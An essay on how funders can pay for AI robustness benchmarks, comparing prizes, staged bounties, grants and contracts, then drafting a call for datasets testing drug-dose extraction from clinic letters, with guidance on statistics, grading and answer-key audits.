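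Research on prizes in other fields doesn't settle how well they work. *The impact of innovation inducement prizes*, a 2013 review published by the British innovation foundation Nesta, found few evaluations of whether prizes led to more innovation, and fewer still that dealt with additionality (whether the innovation would have happened without the prize). Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes and would benefit from a stronger claim, describes the evidence on cause and effect as "still emerging". It says prizes are hard to compare because funders tailor each one to its problem.

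The historical evidence is less favourable. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan (2015) used samples of inventors and exhibition prizes from Britain, France and the United States, and found that administered rewards had several disadvantages in design and practice. She also warned that famous cases such as the Longitude Prize may mislead. Inventors could often sell the physical inventions these prizes rewarded. A robustness dataset has a weaker market, so a failed prize system leaves fewer alternatives.

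American legislators are nonetheless considering more prizes for AI. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Cory Booker's office, describes a bill under which the National Science Foundation would run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million. The foundation would have to write success metrics and validation protocols for each challenge, which is the right requirement if prizes depend on verification. The listed topics include cybersecurity, bias and explainability, but not robustness by name. As of October 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law.

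Federal agencies can already offer prizes without the new bill. Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes* that a 2010 law gave all of them a clearer and simpler way to do so. The bill would mainly add a dedicated programme and a minimum prize of $1 million, which would suit a hard technical target better than a dataset. SafeBench's entire prize pool was $250,000, shared by eight teams.

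### What can an entrant expect to earn?

SafeBench awarded $250,000 in prizes, or about $2,500 for each of its nearly 100 entries. About 8% of entries won, and the average prize was $31,250.

By comparison, the maths dataset used as an example earlier would probably cost $37,500 to build, before anyone pays to run the models. This assumes that each of 250 templates takes two hours to write and test and another person an hour to check, for a total of 750 hours at $50 an hour. An entrant who had to cover this cost would need a 75% chance of winning a $50,000 prize to break even, but only about 3% of SafeBench entries won a prize of that size.

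The prize pool would have to be $3.75 million to cover the costs of 100 such entries. A funder could commission eight of the datasets for $300,000. The prize looks cheaper to the funder only because others pay for the remaining 92 entries.

Larger benchmarks cost far more. Open Philanthropy recommended $517,693 over two years for a University of Cambridge team to build a test of how well AI agents do data science. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* records a grant of $1.7 million, also over two years, for a test of scientific research skills. Both grants pay for complicated agent tasks, so a set of maths questions should cost much less. But even the smaller grant is about 200 times the $2,500 the average SafeBench entry earned.

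Publication, reputation, existing salaries and grants from other funders must therefore supply most of the incentive to enter. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations lists Cybench among the benchmarks funded through the foundation's 2023 call, so a grant had already helped to pay for Cybench when it won $50,000 from SafeBench in 2025.

People who already have a salary or stipend can enter such a contest most easily, and they can spread the risk by entering several. A laboratory that enters ten contests with an 8% chance in each has a 57% chance of winning at least once, while a person who can enter only one has an 8% chance.

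This is a particular problem for robustness data, because the people who see unusual inputs are often not AI researchers. A hospital technician may know which scanner produces images that confuse a model, and an Igbo teacher may spot a badly translated maths problem at once. Neither is likely to be able to spend months working unpaid on a contest entry.

Challenge Works argues that prizes lower barriers to entry and attract "unusual suspects" because they specify a goal and leave the method open. This is partly true. The K Prize's winner worked alone in Brazil, and a funder choosing among well-known laboratories would probably not have found him. But that contest also offered entrants free computing power. Without such help, opening a contest to everyone does not reduce the cost of completing an entry.

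A commenter on the review of prize research said that money may matter more in small contests for unglamorous problems than in famous competitions, because winning a small contest brings little publicity. Cleaning up labels in a neglected language is that kind of problem, so a funder can't rely on reputation to make up for a small prize.

### The UK's staged bounty

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a bounty in 2024–25 that was open to anyone and did not require applicants to build a whole test before knowing whether they would be paid. The bounty sought tests of dangerous capabilities in autonomous AI agents, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. AISI also offered to buy or license scaffolding, the software and prompts that help a model act as an agent. The same procedure could work for robustness datasets, although AISI was not seeking them.

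Applicants first submitted a design. AISI extended the deadline from 30 November to 14 December 2024 because interest was higher than it had expected. It planned to have a member of its technical staff review each design, and to tell applicants by 19 January 2025 whether they could go on to build it.

Applicants who went on to build a test would receive £2,000 for computing costs and agree a timeline with AISI. They would get repeated feedback as they worked, and AISI would try to tell them early how likely they were to receive the full payment. It also offered to match applicants with similar ideas, which reduces duplication. The final deadline was 15 March 2025.

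AISI promised full payment only for finished tests that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional ones. The amount depended on the task's quality and the development time it required, so a slow builder could not bill for extra hours.

A rejected applicant lost only the time spent designing a benchmark. A builder whose benchmark failed the final check could still lose weeks of unpaid work, but by then AISI had approved the idea and commented on the construction. AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* specified the code structure and required everyone to use Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running tests, so AISI didn't have to learn a new harness for every submission.

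The bounty's procedure is a good model, but AISI does not appear to have published how many designs it received, how many tests it accepted or how much it paid. In 2025 AISI advertised a services contract for a research partner to work on tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities, much the same area as the bounty. AISI may have wanted steady help as well as new ideas, so the contract doesn't mean the bounty had failed.

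### METR's task bounty

More is known about a similar bounty from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Under its early terms, METR paid $200 for a detailed specification of a task and gave people who suggested a useful idea a one-in-ten chance of $200. For a finished task, it paid three times what it would cost to hire someone to do it. A task that would take a $100-an-hour engineer ten hours earned $3,000, or up to $4,500 with a bonus for qualities such as relevance to a serious risk.

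METR later simplified the rate to at least $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task, while AISI paid according to the time needed to build the task. METR's rule rewards long tasks, which METR needed because models were already doing well on short ones. The rule would be a poor one for most robustness data, because a maths question that takes two minutes to answer would earn $10, however carefully somebody had written and checked it.

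The rule also gave contributors a reason to exaggerate. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) explains that METR's own testers never completed the author's task, so METR estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a tester the author had recruited. Both the author and the tester earned more if that number was higher. abstractapplic says that they reported it honestly, but found the incentive disquieting.

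METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one figure must be wrong. This probably affected METR's published trend very little, since the result barely changed when abstractapplic reran the analysis without the tasks whose length METR had only estimated.

METR paid out more than $100,000, enough at the basic rate for roughly 330 hours' worth of tasks, or 33 tasks of ten hours each. METR said quality assurance was its main difficulty in assessing submissions. Because a task could have ambiguous instructions, a faulty grader or an accidental shortcut, METR required someone other than the author to work through each one, and could pay less for parts nobody had tested.

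Checking and measuring were expensive. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the METR paper, told abstractapplic that METR had spent over $150,000 paying people to attempt tasks and record their times, not including bounty payments. A funder who budgets only for rewards may therefore need at least as much again for checks.

Keeping the tasks secret was also difficult. METR's *Introduction* to the programme told contributors to keep tasks off the public web, make shared files private and turn off ChatGPT's chat history. But abstractapplic points out that METR had no good way of knowing whether a contributor had reused an idea elsewhere. The risk that a private test will leak grows with the number of people a bounty pays.

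METR stopped accepting new bounty submissions in November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason, but invites people who still want to build tasks to do so as contractors. Using contractors instead makes sense if quality is the main problem, because a contractor can apply METR's training to later tasks, whereas a bounty brings in new people who may repeat the same mistakes.

Language models have since made open bounties harder to run. Briefly's *Curl shutters bug bounty program to stop AI slop* reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided to end its payments for bug reports in January 2026 because maintainers were struggling to assess a flood of AI-generated submissions. A bounty for test questions would be just as vulnerable to this, because a model can write a thousand plausible questions for very little money, and a person still needs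 several minutes to reject each one.

### What grants and contracts buy

Grant applicants can face odds about as poor as prize entrants do, but those who fail have done less unpaid work. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* (2026) told applicants that they might have a 10% chance of success, close to SafeBench's 8%. An unsuccessful grant applicant has only written a proposal, whereas most SafeBench entrants had built a benchmark.

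The Innovate UK call offered at least £4.5 million for projects costing £500,000 to £750,000 each. The grant covers up to 70% of costs, depending on the size of the business. At the highest rate, the money would pay for about 9 to 13 projects, and the partners would have to find the remaining £150,000 to £225,000 for each. They therefore carry some of the risk, and a team without other income may not be able to take part.

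Each project must deliver an open benchmark with a dataset, harness, rules and documentation, plus a larger curated dataset and the terms on which others can use it. Applicants had to show what their work would add to existing benchmarks. Projects last 6 to 12 months and must end by August 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

These terms suit expensive data held by known organisations. The call covers health, life sciences and advanced materials, where newcomers can't just download the records or measurements they need. A consortium can bring together a hospital that owns the scans and a company that knows how to label them. In a contest open to everyone, most entrants couldn't start because they wouldn't have the data.

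The call has two weaknesses for robustness. The benchmark is a representative sample of the larger dataset, which others may license for training, so it will mostly test models on familiar data. A robustness funder should ask for benchmark items from a different hospital or a later year. The benchmark must also be openly accessible, which exposes it to contamination from the day it is released.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made larger grants. In 2023 it asked for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents do real-world tasks, and expected to give $300,000 to $3 million per grant over six months to two years. It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million, a hundred times SafeBench's prize pool. The terms excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests under jailbreaks or similar attacks, even in projects about robustness, so most of this money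 did little to fill the gap in robustness data.

For its 2025 call on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy suggested spending no more than an hour on an expression of interest and expected a full proposal to take another two to six hours. At $100 an hour, a team that already had a plan would risk at most about $700 of staff time before a final decision. Open Philanthropy planned to reply within about three weeks at each stage, which would leave more time for building the dataset.

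The criteria were demanding, and a robustness funder could copy them. High scores had to correspond to good real-world performance, and builders were to keep a representative private test set and measure how its scores differed from scores on public items. The foundation also invited uncontaminated versions of leading benchmarks, similar to GSM1k but harder. This is close to paying for robustness data, although the call was mainly about catastrophic risk.

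A funder can also pay a large grant for a test that soon becomes too easy. Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that some relevant benchmarks were already saturated or close to it. One was LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from its own earlier call, on which a single model had matched human experts in two of five categories. A two-year grant for a fixed set of questions is therefore riskier than one for a generator or collection process that can keep producing new questions.

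Grants and contracts also depend on the funder knowing whom to ask. While a problem is still unclear, Challenge Works suggests using grants to fund speculative work by research institutions and prizes to reach a wider range of people. AISI's bounty combines parts of both by choosing designs in an open call and then supporting the people who build them. For robustness datasets, this approach usually makes more sense than a prize for finished work.

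| What the funder wants | Best way to pay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of an existing test, such as renumbered maths problems | Contract with one team | The work is easy to specify, and several teams would mostly repeat one another |
| Kinds of shift that nobody has tested | Open call for short designs, then paid pilots | The funder doesn't know who has the best idea, and only a pilot can show whether it works |
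| Natural shifts in hospital, satellite or industrial data | Grant to a group that includes the data's owner | Access and labelling are expensive, and few teams can provide them |
| Separate tasks for testing agents | Staged bounty with feedback | Many people can contribute, but each task needs a careful check |
| Successful attacks on a model or defence | Bounty for each distinct attack | The funder can confirm success quickly and does not know who will find a weakness |
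| A private test set | Contract with a small team | Fewer people can leak the items, and the funder can inspect the work as it proceeds |
| High scores on a sound, unseen test | Prize | The score is easy to verify, and the winner may be someone unknown |
| Corrections and new items after release | Contract for several years, plus a bounty for confirmed errors | Routine upkeep earns little credit, while outsiders can spot mistakes that the builders miss |

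## What should the call for entries specify?

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and wants to know whether models that extract drug doses from clinic letters stay accurate when a letter has an unfamiliar layout, irrelevant numbers or a poor scan. This example and the indented clauses in this section are invented. An open call suits the problem because pharmacists, hospital clerks and small research groups may know of letters that cause models to make errors. But entrants build what the call rewards, so each clause has to rule out datasets that meet its wording but measure nothing useful.

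In one of the letters, a doctor writes that Mrs Hall takes one 500 mg tablet of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. The correct output is "metformin, 500 mg, twice daily". A version of the letter with irrelevant numbers also mentions her weight (82 kg) and the 850 mg tablets she took until March.

### What published guidance offers

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark, drawn from published work and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. It scores 24 widely used benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion, where 10 means partly met. The average was 10.7 for design but only 6.1 for implementation, which includes the code others need to run the test. Fourteen benchmarks neither tested models repeatedly nor reported uncertainty, and 17 had no script for easily reproducing the original results.

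The criteria are better for catching omissions than for choosing a winner. They carry equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as involving experts in the field. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could raise a score by meeting the easy criteria. They also did not judge whether each benchmark measures what it claims to, since that would take specialists in each subject.

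The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues has a longer checklist for risk, but its sample has limits. They searched AI conferences and preprints by keyword, then classified benchmarks in batches. They stopped finding new patterns at about 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find common faults, but the sample is not random, and they describe their counts as indicative. The search terms included "adversarial" but not "robustness" or "distribution shift", so the review may have missed many tests of natural shifts.

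Standards bodies have mostly produced drafts. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on its guidance on running automated benchmarks and does not appear to have published a final version. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Its comment period closed on 6 October. Both are useful background, but the funder must still write its own rules for the letters.

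### The failure and the people it harms

If the call asks only for "datasets on an important weakness in medical AI", an entrant can submit a quiz on drug names and argue that medicine is important. The Inverse Scaling Prize was stricter and made importance a criterion in its rubric, but many entries still failed to show real-world consequences. In a narrow call, the funder can explain once why the weakness is harmful, so that each entrant doesn't have to.

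> The dataset must test whether a system enters the wrong current dose when it copies medication lists from clinic letters into patient records. The patients at risk are those whose doctor or pharmacist relies on the record without rereading the letter. A pharmacist who works with such records must help design the test.

The call should also list what the test does not cover, such as handwriting, other languages and whether the doctor prescribed a sensible dose. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 72 came with a statement of the risks they did not cover. Without such a list, a hospital could take a good score on typed letters as evidence that a system can read handwritten ones.

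Entrants should also explain how their work differs from existing tests. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, already has a drug-dose task in which the model reads a snippet from a case report. A dataset of whole letters with real layouts and scanning faults would add much more than another set of clean snippets.

### Which letters, and from where?

An entrant could meet a requirement for "diverse layouts and scan qualities" by taking 300 letters from one hospital, changing the fonts and blurring the pages. Records from different clinics can vary much more than that. In *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025), most models did well on records from two clinics, but on records from two others, some models got perfect scores and some failed completely.

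The number of clinics can matter more than the number of letters. Letters from one clinic often share a template, so a model that misreads one is likely to misread others. If m letters come from each clinic and results within a clinic have a correlation of r, then n letters are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number of letters = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 300 letters from 10 clinics give about as much information as 77 independent letters, while 300 from 100 clinics give as much as 250. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 10 clinics and 6 with 100.

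NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population. The funder cares about letters in general, so the margin has to allow for which letters happened to be sampled.

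The call should also define "irrelevant numbers" as numbers that a model might mistake for a dose. Otherwise, an entrant could put a phone number in every footer. In the study of clinic records, models sometimes read "250 g" as a daily count of 250 tablets or films.

Entrants must draw letters at random from at least 100 clinics, with no more than six from each. Added numbers must include past doses, doses of stopped drugs, weights and test results. Pharmacists must sort each kind of alteration into mild and severe. Entrants must keep every letter they reject and record why.

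Sorting by severity shows where performance starts to fall, but each level needs enough documents. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) sorted its handwritten prescriptions into average and poor legibility. Only three of its 15 documents were in the poor group, so misreading one of them lowers the share of that group read correctly by 33 percentage points.

### An ordinary version of every letter

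The call should require a control set that contains an ordinary version of each altered letter, with the same drugs and doses. If the call only asks for "a baseline", an entrant could compare typed letters about healthy patients with scanned letters about patients who take twelve drugs. Scores would then fall even if the scans were perfect, because the scanned letters list more drugs.

Some natural shifts leave an unshifted copy that can serve as a control. For example, when one clinic faxes a letter to another, the sender may still have the electronic original, which can be paired with the fax. Organizers should ask for some such pairs in the call, since results on synthetic shifts were a poor guide to results on natural ones in the image studies.

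Matched pairs also make a small drop easier to detect. For a single score, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent letters:

| Independent letters | Margin of error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 300 | ±5.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 8,000 | ±1.0 point |

Reuel and colleagues pass on advice that a benchmark should reliably detect an improvement of 1%. Even getting the margin of error down to 1 point would take about 8,000 letters, which is unrealistic if pharmacists have to check them all. Detecting a drop of 5 points is a more practical target.

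Suppose a model reads one current dose in each of 300 letters, first in the ordinary version and then in the altered one:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version right | 249 | 21 |
| Ordinary version wrong | 6 | 24 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If these scores came from two separate sets of 300 letters, the margin of error on the 5-point drop would be about 5.3 points, so the drop might not be real. One set could have contained harder letters by chance.

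Pairing removes that source of chance because both scores come from the same letters. In 273 pairs the model got the same result twice, so the drop depends only on the other 27. If b is the number of pairs in which only the ordinary version was right, c the number in which only the altered version was right, and n the number of pairs:

margin of error of the drop = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

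Here, b is 21 and c is 6, which gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the drop is probably between 1.7 and 8.3 points. Two separate sets would need about 750 letters each to be as precise. If the true results followed this pattern, 300 pairs would detect the drop about 83% of the time, and two separate sets of 300 would detect it about 46% of the time.

Pairing reduces the margin only because the model tends to fail on the same letters in both versions.

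The dataset must contain at least 600 letters. Each letter needs an ordinary version and three altered ones: one with a new layout, one with added numbers and one that is poorly scanned. Half of each kind of alteration must be mild and half severe. Entrants must run every model five times and report each drop in performance with a margin of error that accounts for the pairing of ordinary and altered versions and for letters from the same clinic.

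This gives 2,400 items, with 300 pairs for each change at each level of severity. The repeated runs reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers but can't make up for too few letters or clinics.

### Correct answers

An entrant could satisfy "experts must verify the answers" by having one pharmacist skim the list, or by copying doses from a hospital database that doctors already use. Routine records are not reliable enough to count as verified answers. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared routine cancer care data with manually reviewed values and found mismatches in about 7.5% of the test data.

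Errors at that rate would distort the model's measured accuracy more than they would distort the measured drop. If 7.5% of the official doses were wrong and the model never matched the wrong ones, its scores in the example would fall from 90% to about 83% and from 85% to about 79%. The drop would shrink only from 5 points to 4.6, because each wrong dose counts against both versions of a letter. The scores would still badly mislead a hospital deciding whether the system is accurate enough.

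Some documents don't support a single right answer. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* describes leaflets that cover several strengths of a product without making clear which dose belongs to which strength, so a careful reader can only report that the dose is unclear.

Poor scans can also change the right answer. If a fax loses the decimal point in "2.5 mg", the person who receives it cannot recover the intended dose, so the system should flag the dose for someone to check. An answer key copied from the original document would penalise that flag and reward a lucky guess.

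Two pharmacists who have not seen any model's output must independently record the doses in each ordinary letter, and a third must settle disagreements. Two other pharmacists must read each poor scan without seeing the original. If they cannot recover a dose, the correct response for a model is to flag it. Entrants must publish how often the pharmacists disagreed.

### How well do people do?

An entrant can also satisfy a requirement to "report human performance" with little effort. Almost any model would look good compared with three students rushing through 20 blurred letters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that human baselines themselves be statistically robust, and 20 letters are too few for that.

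A fair comparison with pharmacists shows whether a model's drop in score reflects a weakness in the model or an illegible page. *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models (LLMs)* found that three GPT models did better on handwritten medication lists that people found more legible. If a model loses 16 points on the severe scans and pharmacists lose 15, the clinic needs a better scanner, but if pharmacists lose only 2, the model has a weakness that its developer should fix.

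> At least ten people who do this work must read 100 ordinary letters and 100 letters with each kind of alteration, in the time they would normally have. No reader may see two versions of the same letter.

With 100 letters and 95% accuracy, the margin of error is about 4 points. No reader may see two versions of the same letter, because a reader who had seen the clean copy could remember the dose.

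### What should a wrong dose cost?

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only measure was the share of results in one of two categories, such as pass and fail. A dose extractor needs more than two categories because it can give the right dose, give a wrong one, miss one, invent one or flag one for a person to check.

If the call specifies only "accuracy", an entrant can calculate it on only the records that the model processed. In the study of clinic records, Qwen3 8B was competitive on accuracy but processed only 48% of the records. If it was right on 95% of those, it was right on about 46% of all records.

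Penalising only wrong answers creates the opposite problem, because a system can avoid every error by flagging every dose. The funder can balance the two by giving each outcome a cost. Here are three imaginary systems, each reading 1,000 doses, with a flag costing 1 unit:

| System | Right | Wrong | Flagged | Total cost if a wrong dose costs 20 | Total cost if a wrong dose costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
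| Answers everything | 950 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Flags doubtful doses | 840 | 10 | 150 | 350 | 180 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The system that answers everything has the highest accuracy, but if a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as a flag, it is no better than a system that flags every case. The cautious system is better whenever a wrong dose is more than 3.75 times as bad as a flag. Hospitals will disagree about this ratio, so entrants should publish their counts of wrong doses and flags and let each hospital apply its own weighting.

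Some wrong doses are also worse than others. Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues' own example tests how models respond to teenagers' mental-health problems. It uses a clinical scale from 0 to 3, whose levels experts converted into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Pharmacists could weight dosing errors the same way, so that a tenfold overdose counts for much more than a slightly low dose of a vitamin.

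A benchmark for extracting doses from prescriptions should count invented doses separately, because a metric that checks only whether the model found the real doses would miss them. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* reports that a large language model scored high on daily doses but also produced false positives.

For each kind of letter, entrants must report how many doses were right, wrong, missing, invented or flagged. Before anyone runs a model, a panel of pharmacists will set the penalties used for ranking. Entrants must also report the results of two simple programs, one that flags everything and one that always gives each drug's most common dose.

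The program that always gives the most common dose shows how well a model could score without reading the numbers. If most patients on metformin take 500 mg twice a day, that guess will often be correct. The program will probably score the same on ordinary and altered letters, so an uninformative dataset could make guessing look robust.

### The grader and the harness

If the call requires "automatic grading", an entrant's program may accept only exact matches. It would then mark "100mg daily" wrong when the official answer is "100mg once daily". *Extracting Multifaceted Characteristics of Patients With Chronic Disease Comorbidity* gives these two forms as an example of variation that fixed rules struggle to handle. If unfamiliar layouts lead a model to write doses in a different form, its exact-match score will drop even when every dose is right.

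The grader should compare the drug, amount, unit and number of times a day. It must also handle common notation. The prescriptions in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* use codes such as "1-0-1", which means one tablet in the morning, none at midday and one at night. The grader should treat this as the same as twice daily.

The International Network recommends checking an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. Yu and colleagues did this for their mental-health test, and their grader model agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 responses. With so few responses, the true rate could be from about 60% to 90%. For this dataset, the check needs several hundred responses, with enough for each kind of letter to show whether the grader makes more mistakes on altered letters.

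The harness also matters, because a language model may never see the scan. In many systems, separate software first turns the image into text. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* traced four errors to this step, including one where the software turned "I/IV" into "1/9" and the language model copied the mistake. Using different text-recognition software improved the results slightly. An entrant could therefore create a large drop in performance by choosing bad software, then attribute it to the language model.

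The funder will supply the harness and grader. Models that accept images will receive the page itself. All models will receive text from one fixed text-recognition program, and entrants must report the two results separately. One command must reproduce every published score.

Supplying the software costs the funder some money but saves every entrant from building it. A pharmacist with a good collection of difficult letters could then enter without hiring a programmer.

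### Documentation, consent and licence

A clause requiring that "data must be anonymous and open" could damage this dataset. A common way to protect patients is to leave out identifying details, and *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* omits names, phone numbers and registration numbers from its published list of prescriptions. But in the clinic letters, phone and registration numbers are among the irrelevant numbers that might confuse a model, and covering them with black bars would also change the layout. The builder has to replace these numbers with realistic invented values and use the same replacements in every version of the letter.

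Even then, a rare disease, an unusual job and a small clinic may be enough to identify someone. Innovate UK requires applicants with health data to show that they have proper governance and privacy protection, and to anonymise or de-identify anything they release. The funder could go further and limit the public part to letters that clinicians write on real templates about imaginary patients.

Real letters could stay in a private set. Data owners can submit an unreleased dataset and a task to NIST's new testing programme, described in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), and NIST tests models on the data without giving it to the models' developers. In July 2026 the programme had three tests and results from one model, and it planned to accept very few more tests at first, so the funder can't count on a place. If the funder tests commercial models itself, the hospital's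 permission has to cover sending letters to the companies that run them.

Entrants must show written permission from each data owner for the planned release and for testing, including testing on outside companies' computers. They must replace identifying details the same way in every version of a letter. They must license the public part so that others can correct and redistribute it. They must also document how they selected, altered and labelled the letters, and what the test leaves out.

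Someone other than the author should read the documentation before release. *BRIDGE* describes its drug-dose task as extracting adverse effects, a description apparently copied from the task before it. The instructions to the model are correct, but a reader who checked only the description would misunderstand the test. The funder can start from NIST's draft standard, which lists what dataset documentation should or could include.

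### How tight should the rules be?

Under these clauses, every dataset would use the same harness, costs and kinds of pairs, so judges could compare entries by the quality of their letters and the reliability of their answers, a simpler task than SafeBench's judges faced.

But tight rules limit entrants to failures that the funder has already thought of. Yu and colleagues classed only 2 of the 210 benchmarks as looking for entirely unforeseen risks. They argue that nobody can fully specify safety requirements in advance, and recommend letting outsiders contribute new failures and updating the benchmark as these come in. In the clinic example, a pharmacist might know that letters about two patients sometimes end up in one scanned file, or that a table of doses often loses its headings when it runs onto a second page. Neither problem fits neatly under any of the three changes in the call.

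Tight rules also repeat the funder's mistakes in every entry. If the funder required a text-recognition program that can't read tables, all the datasets would exaggerate the effect of unfamiliar layouts. A long specification also takes time to read and follow, which favours laboratories that employ people to do this.

The best compromise is to specify the measurement strictly and the type of failure more loosely. The Inverse Scaling Prize worked roughly this way, since entrants had to use a fixed format but could choose the task. The clinic funder could spend most of its money on the three named changes and keep a small part for "any other change that leaves the correct dose clear to a pharmacist". Entrants in this open category would first submit 30 matched pairs of ordinary and altered letters. If a model got 9 of the 30 wrong only in the altered version and none wrong only in the ordinary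 one, its accuracy would drop by 30 points, with a margin of error of about 16. That estimate is too imprecise for a benchmark but enough to justify paying for more letters.

Even the rule about pairs will exclude some real failures. A system might read single letters well but confuse old and new doses after processing 50 letters about the same patient. The call should therefore let entrants depart from any clause if they explain why and propose another way to separate the effect of the change from ordinary difficulty. These entries should stay in the open category because judges will find them harder to compare.

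Before opening the call, the funder should publish a draft for comment, along with a few sample letters. NIST, for example, gives people 60 days to comment on its drafts. The funder could also offer a small reward to anyone who describes a useless dataset that would satisfy every clause. It could then close the loophole by rewording the call, having paid a few hundred dollars, rather than discover it after the deadline and possibly have to pay for the useless dataset.

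## How should entries be checked, paid for and maintained?

Suppose a pharmacist and two programmers submit 600 letters to the clinic-letter call, each in an ordinary version and three altered ones. They report that models lose 15 points on the poorly scanned letters. The entry meets every clause of the call, but the funder still doesn't know whether the answer key is right or the 15-point drop is real.

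### Auditing the answer key

To check the key, the funder can draw letters at random and have other pharmacists work out the doses without seeing the entrants' answers. A letter counts as wrong if the key gets any of its doses wrong. If a share e of the letters is wrong, the chance of drawing n letters without a single wrong one is about (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Hence a simple rule:

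no errors in n random items = 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n

A clean sample of 100 letters puts the error rate below 3%, and a clean sample of 150 puts it below 2%. If the pharmacists do find errors, the limit rises:

| Wrong letters found | Limit after 100 letters | Limit after 150 letters | Limit after 300 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
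| 2 | 6.2% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

A funder who requires a sample with no errors will reject good datasets. If only 1% of a dataset's letters are wrong, a sample of 150 will contain at least one wrong letter 78% of the time. If the rules allow two errors, that dataset passes 81% of the time, while one with 5% wrong passes only about 2% of the time. The call should state the error limit and allow at most one repeat sample, because a builder who can ask for a new sample after every failure will eventually pass by chance.

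The funder should draw the sample only after entrants submit their final files. The severe scans need a separate sample because their key includes flags for unreadable doses.

The rule covers only the errors that auditors notice, and auditors can miss most errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 of the benchmark's maths problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The set had changed in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an eightfold difference suggests that the earlier reviewers missed many errors.

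The clinic funder can measure this weakness by mixing in letters whose doses it knows for certain and planting plausible mistakes in their answer key. If the auditors catch only half of those mistakes, a clean sample of 150 letters supports a limit of 4% rather than 2%.

A random sample estimates the error rate but finds few of the errors. Comparing models' answers with the answer key finds many more. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study that ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong official answer. A random sample of 69 questions would have contained about one of those 63.

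*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a careful audit of a medical test by Claude Opus 5.5. The model reviewed questions that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve models tested got wrong. These were shuffled together with 60 questions that all twelve had answered correctly, so the auditor couldn't tell which ones were suspect. A second reviewer was told to defend the official answer to each flagged question, and a flag stood only if that reviewer also rejected the answer. Of 136 flags, 125 stood. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. The audit relied on models, though, and a pharmacist should make the final decision on questions about doses.

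### New models and new letters

To catch entrants who selected letters to produce a drop in accuracy, the funder should run the dataset on models the entrants never used, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did. Entrants could have tried any public model without saying so, so the safest choice is one released after the deadline. If the entrants' models lose 15 points on the scans and a new model with similar accuracy on ordinary letters loses 5, the entrants probably selected the letters. If the new model is also much more accurate on ordinary letters, the smaller drop may just reflect progress.

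Better evidence comes from having a stranger rebuild part of the dataset from its written description, as in that contest's reproducibility criterion. Suppose the stranger makes 100 matched pairs of ordinary and scanned letters from other clinics, and models lose 5 points on the scanned versions, compared with 15 in the original dataset. The difference between the two drops is 10 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If models lost 10 points on the rebuilt letters, the difference would be only 5 points and could be due to chance. A rebuild of this size can therefore detect heavy selection but not mild selection.

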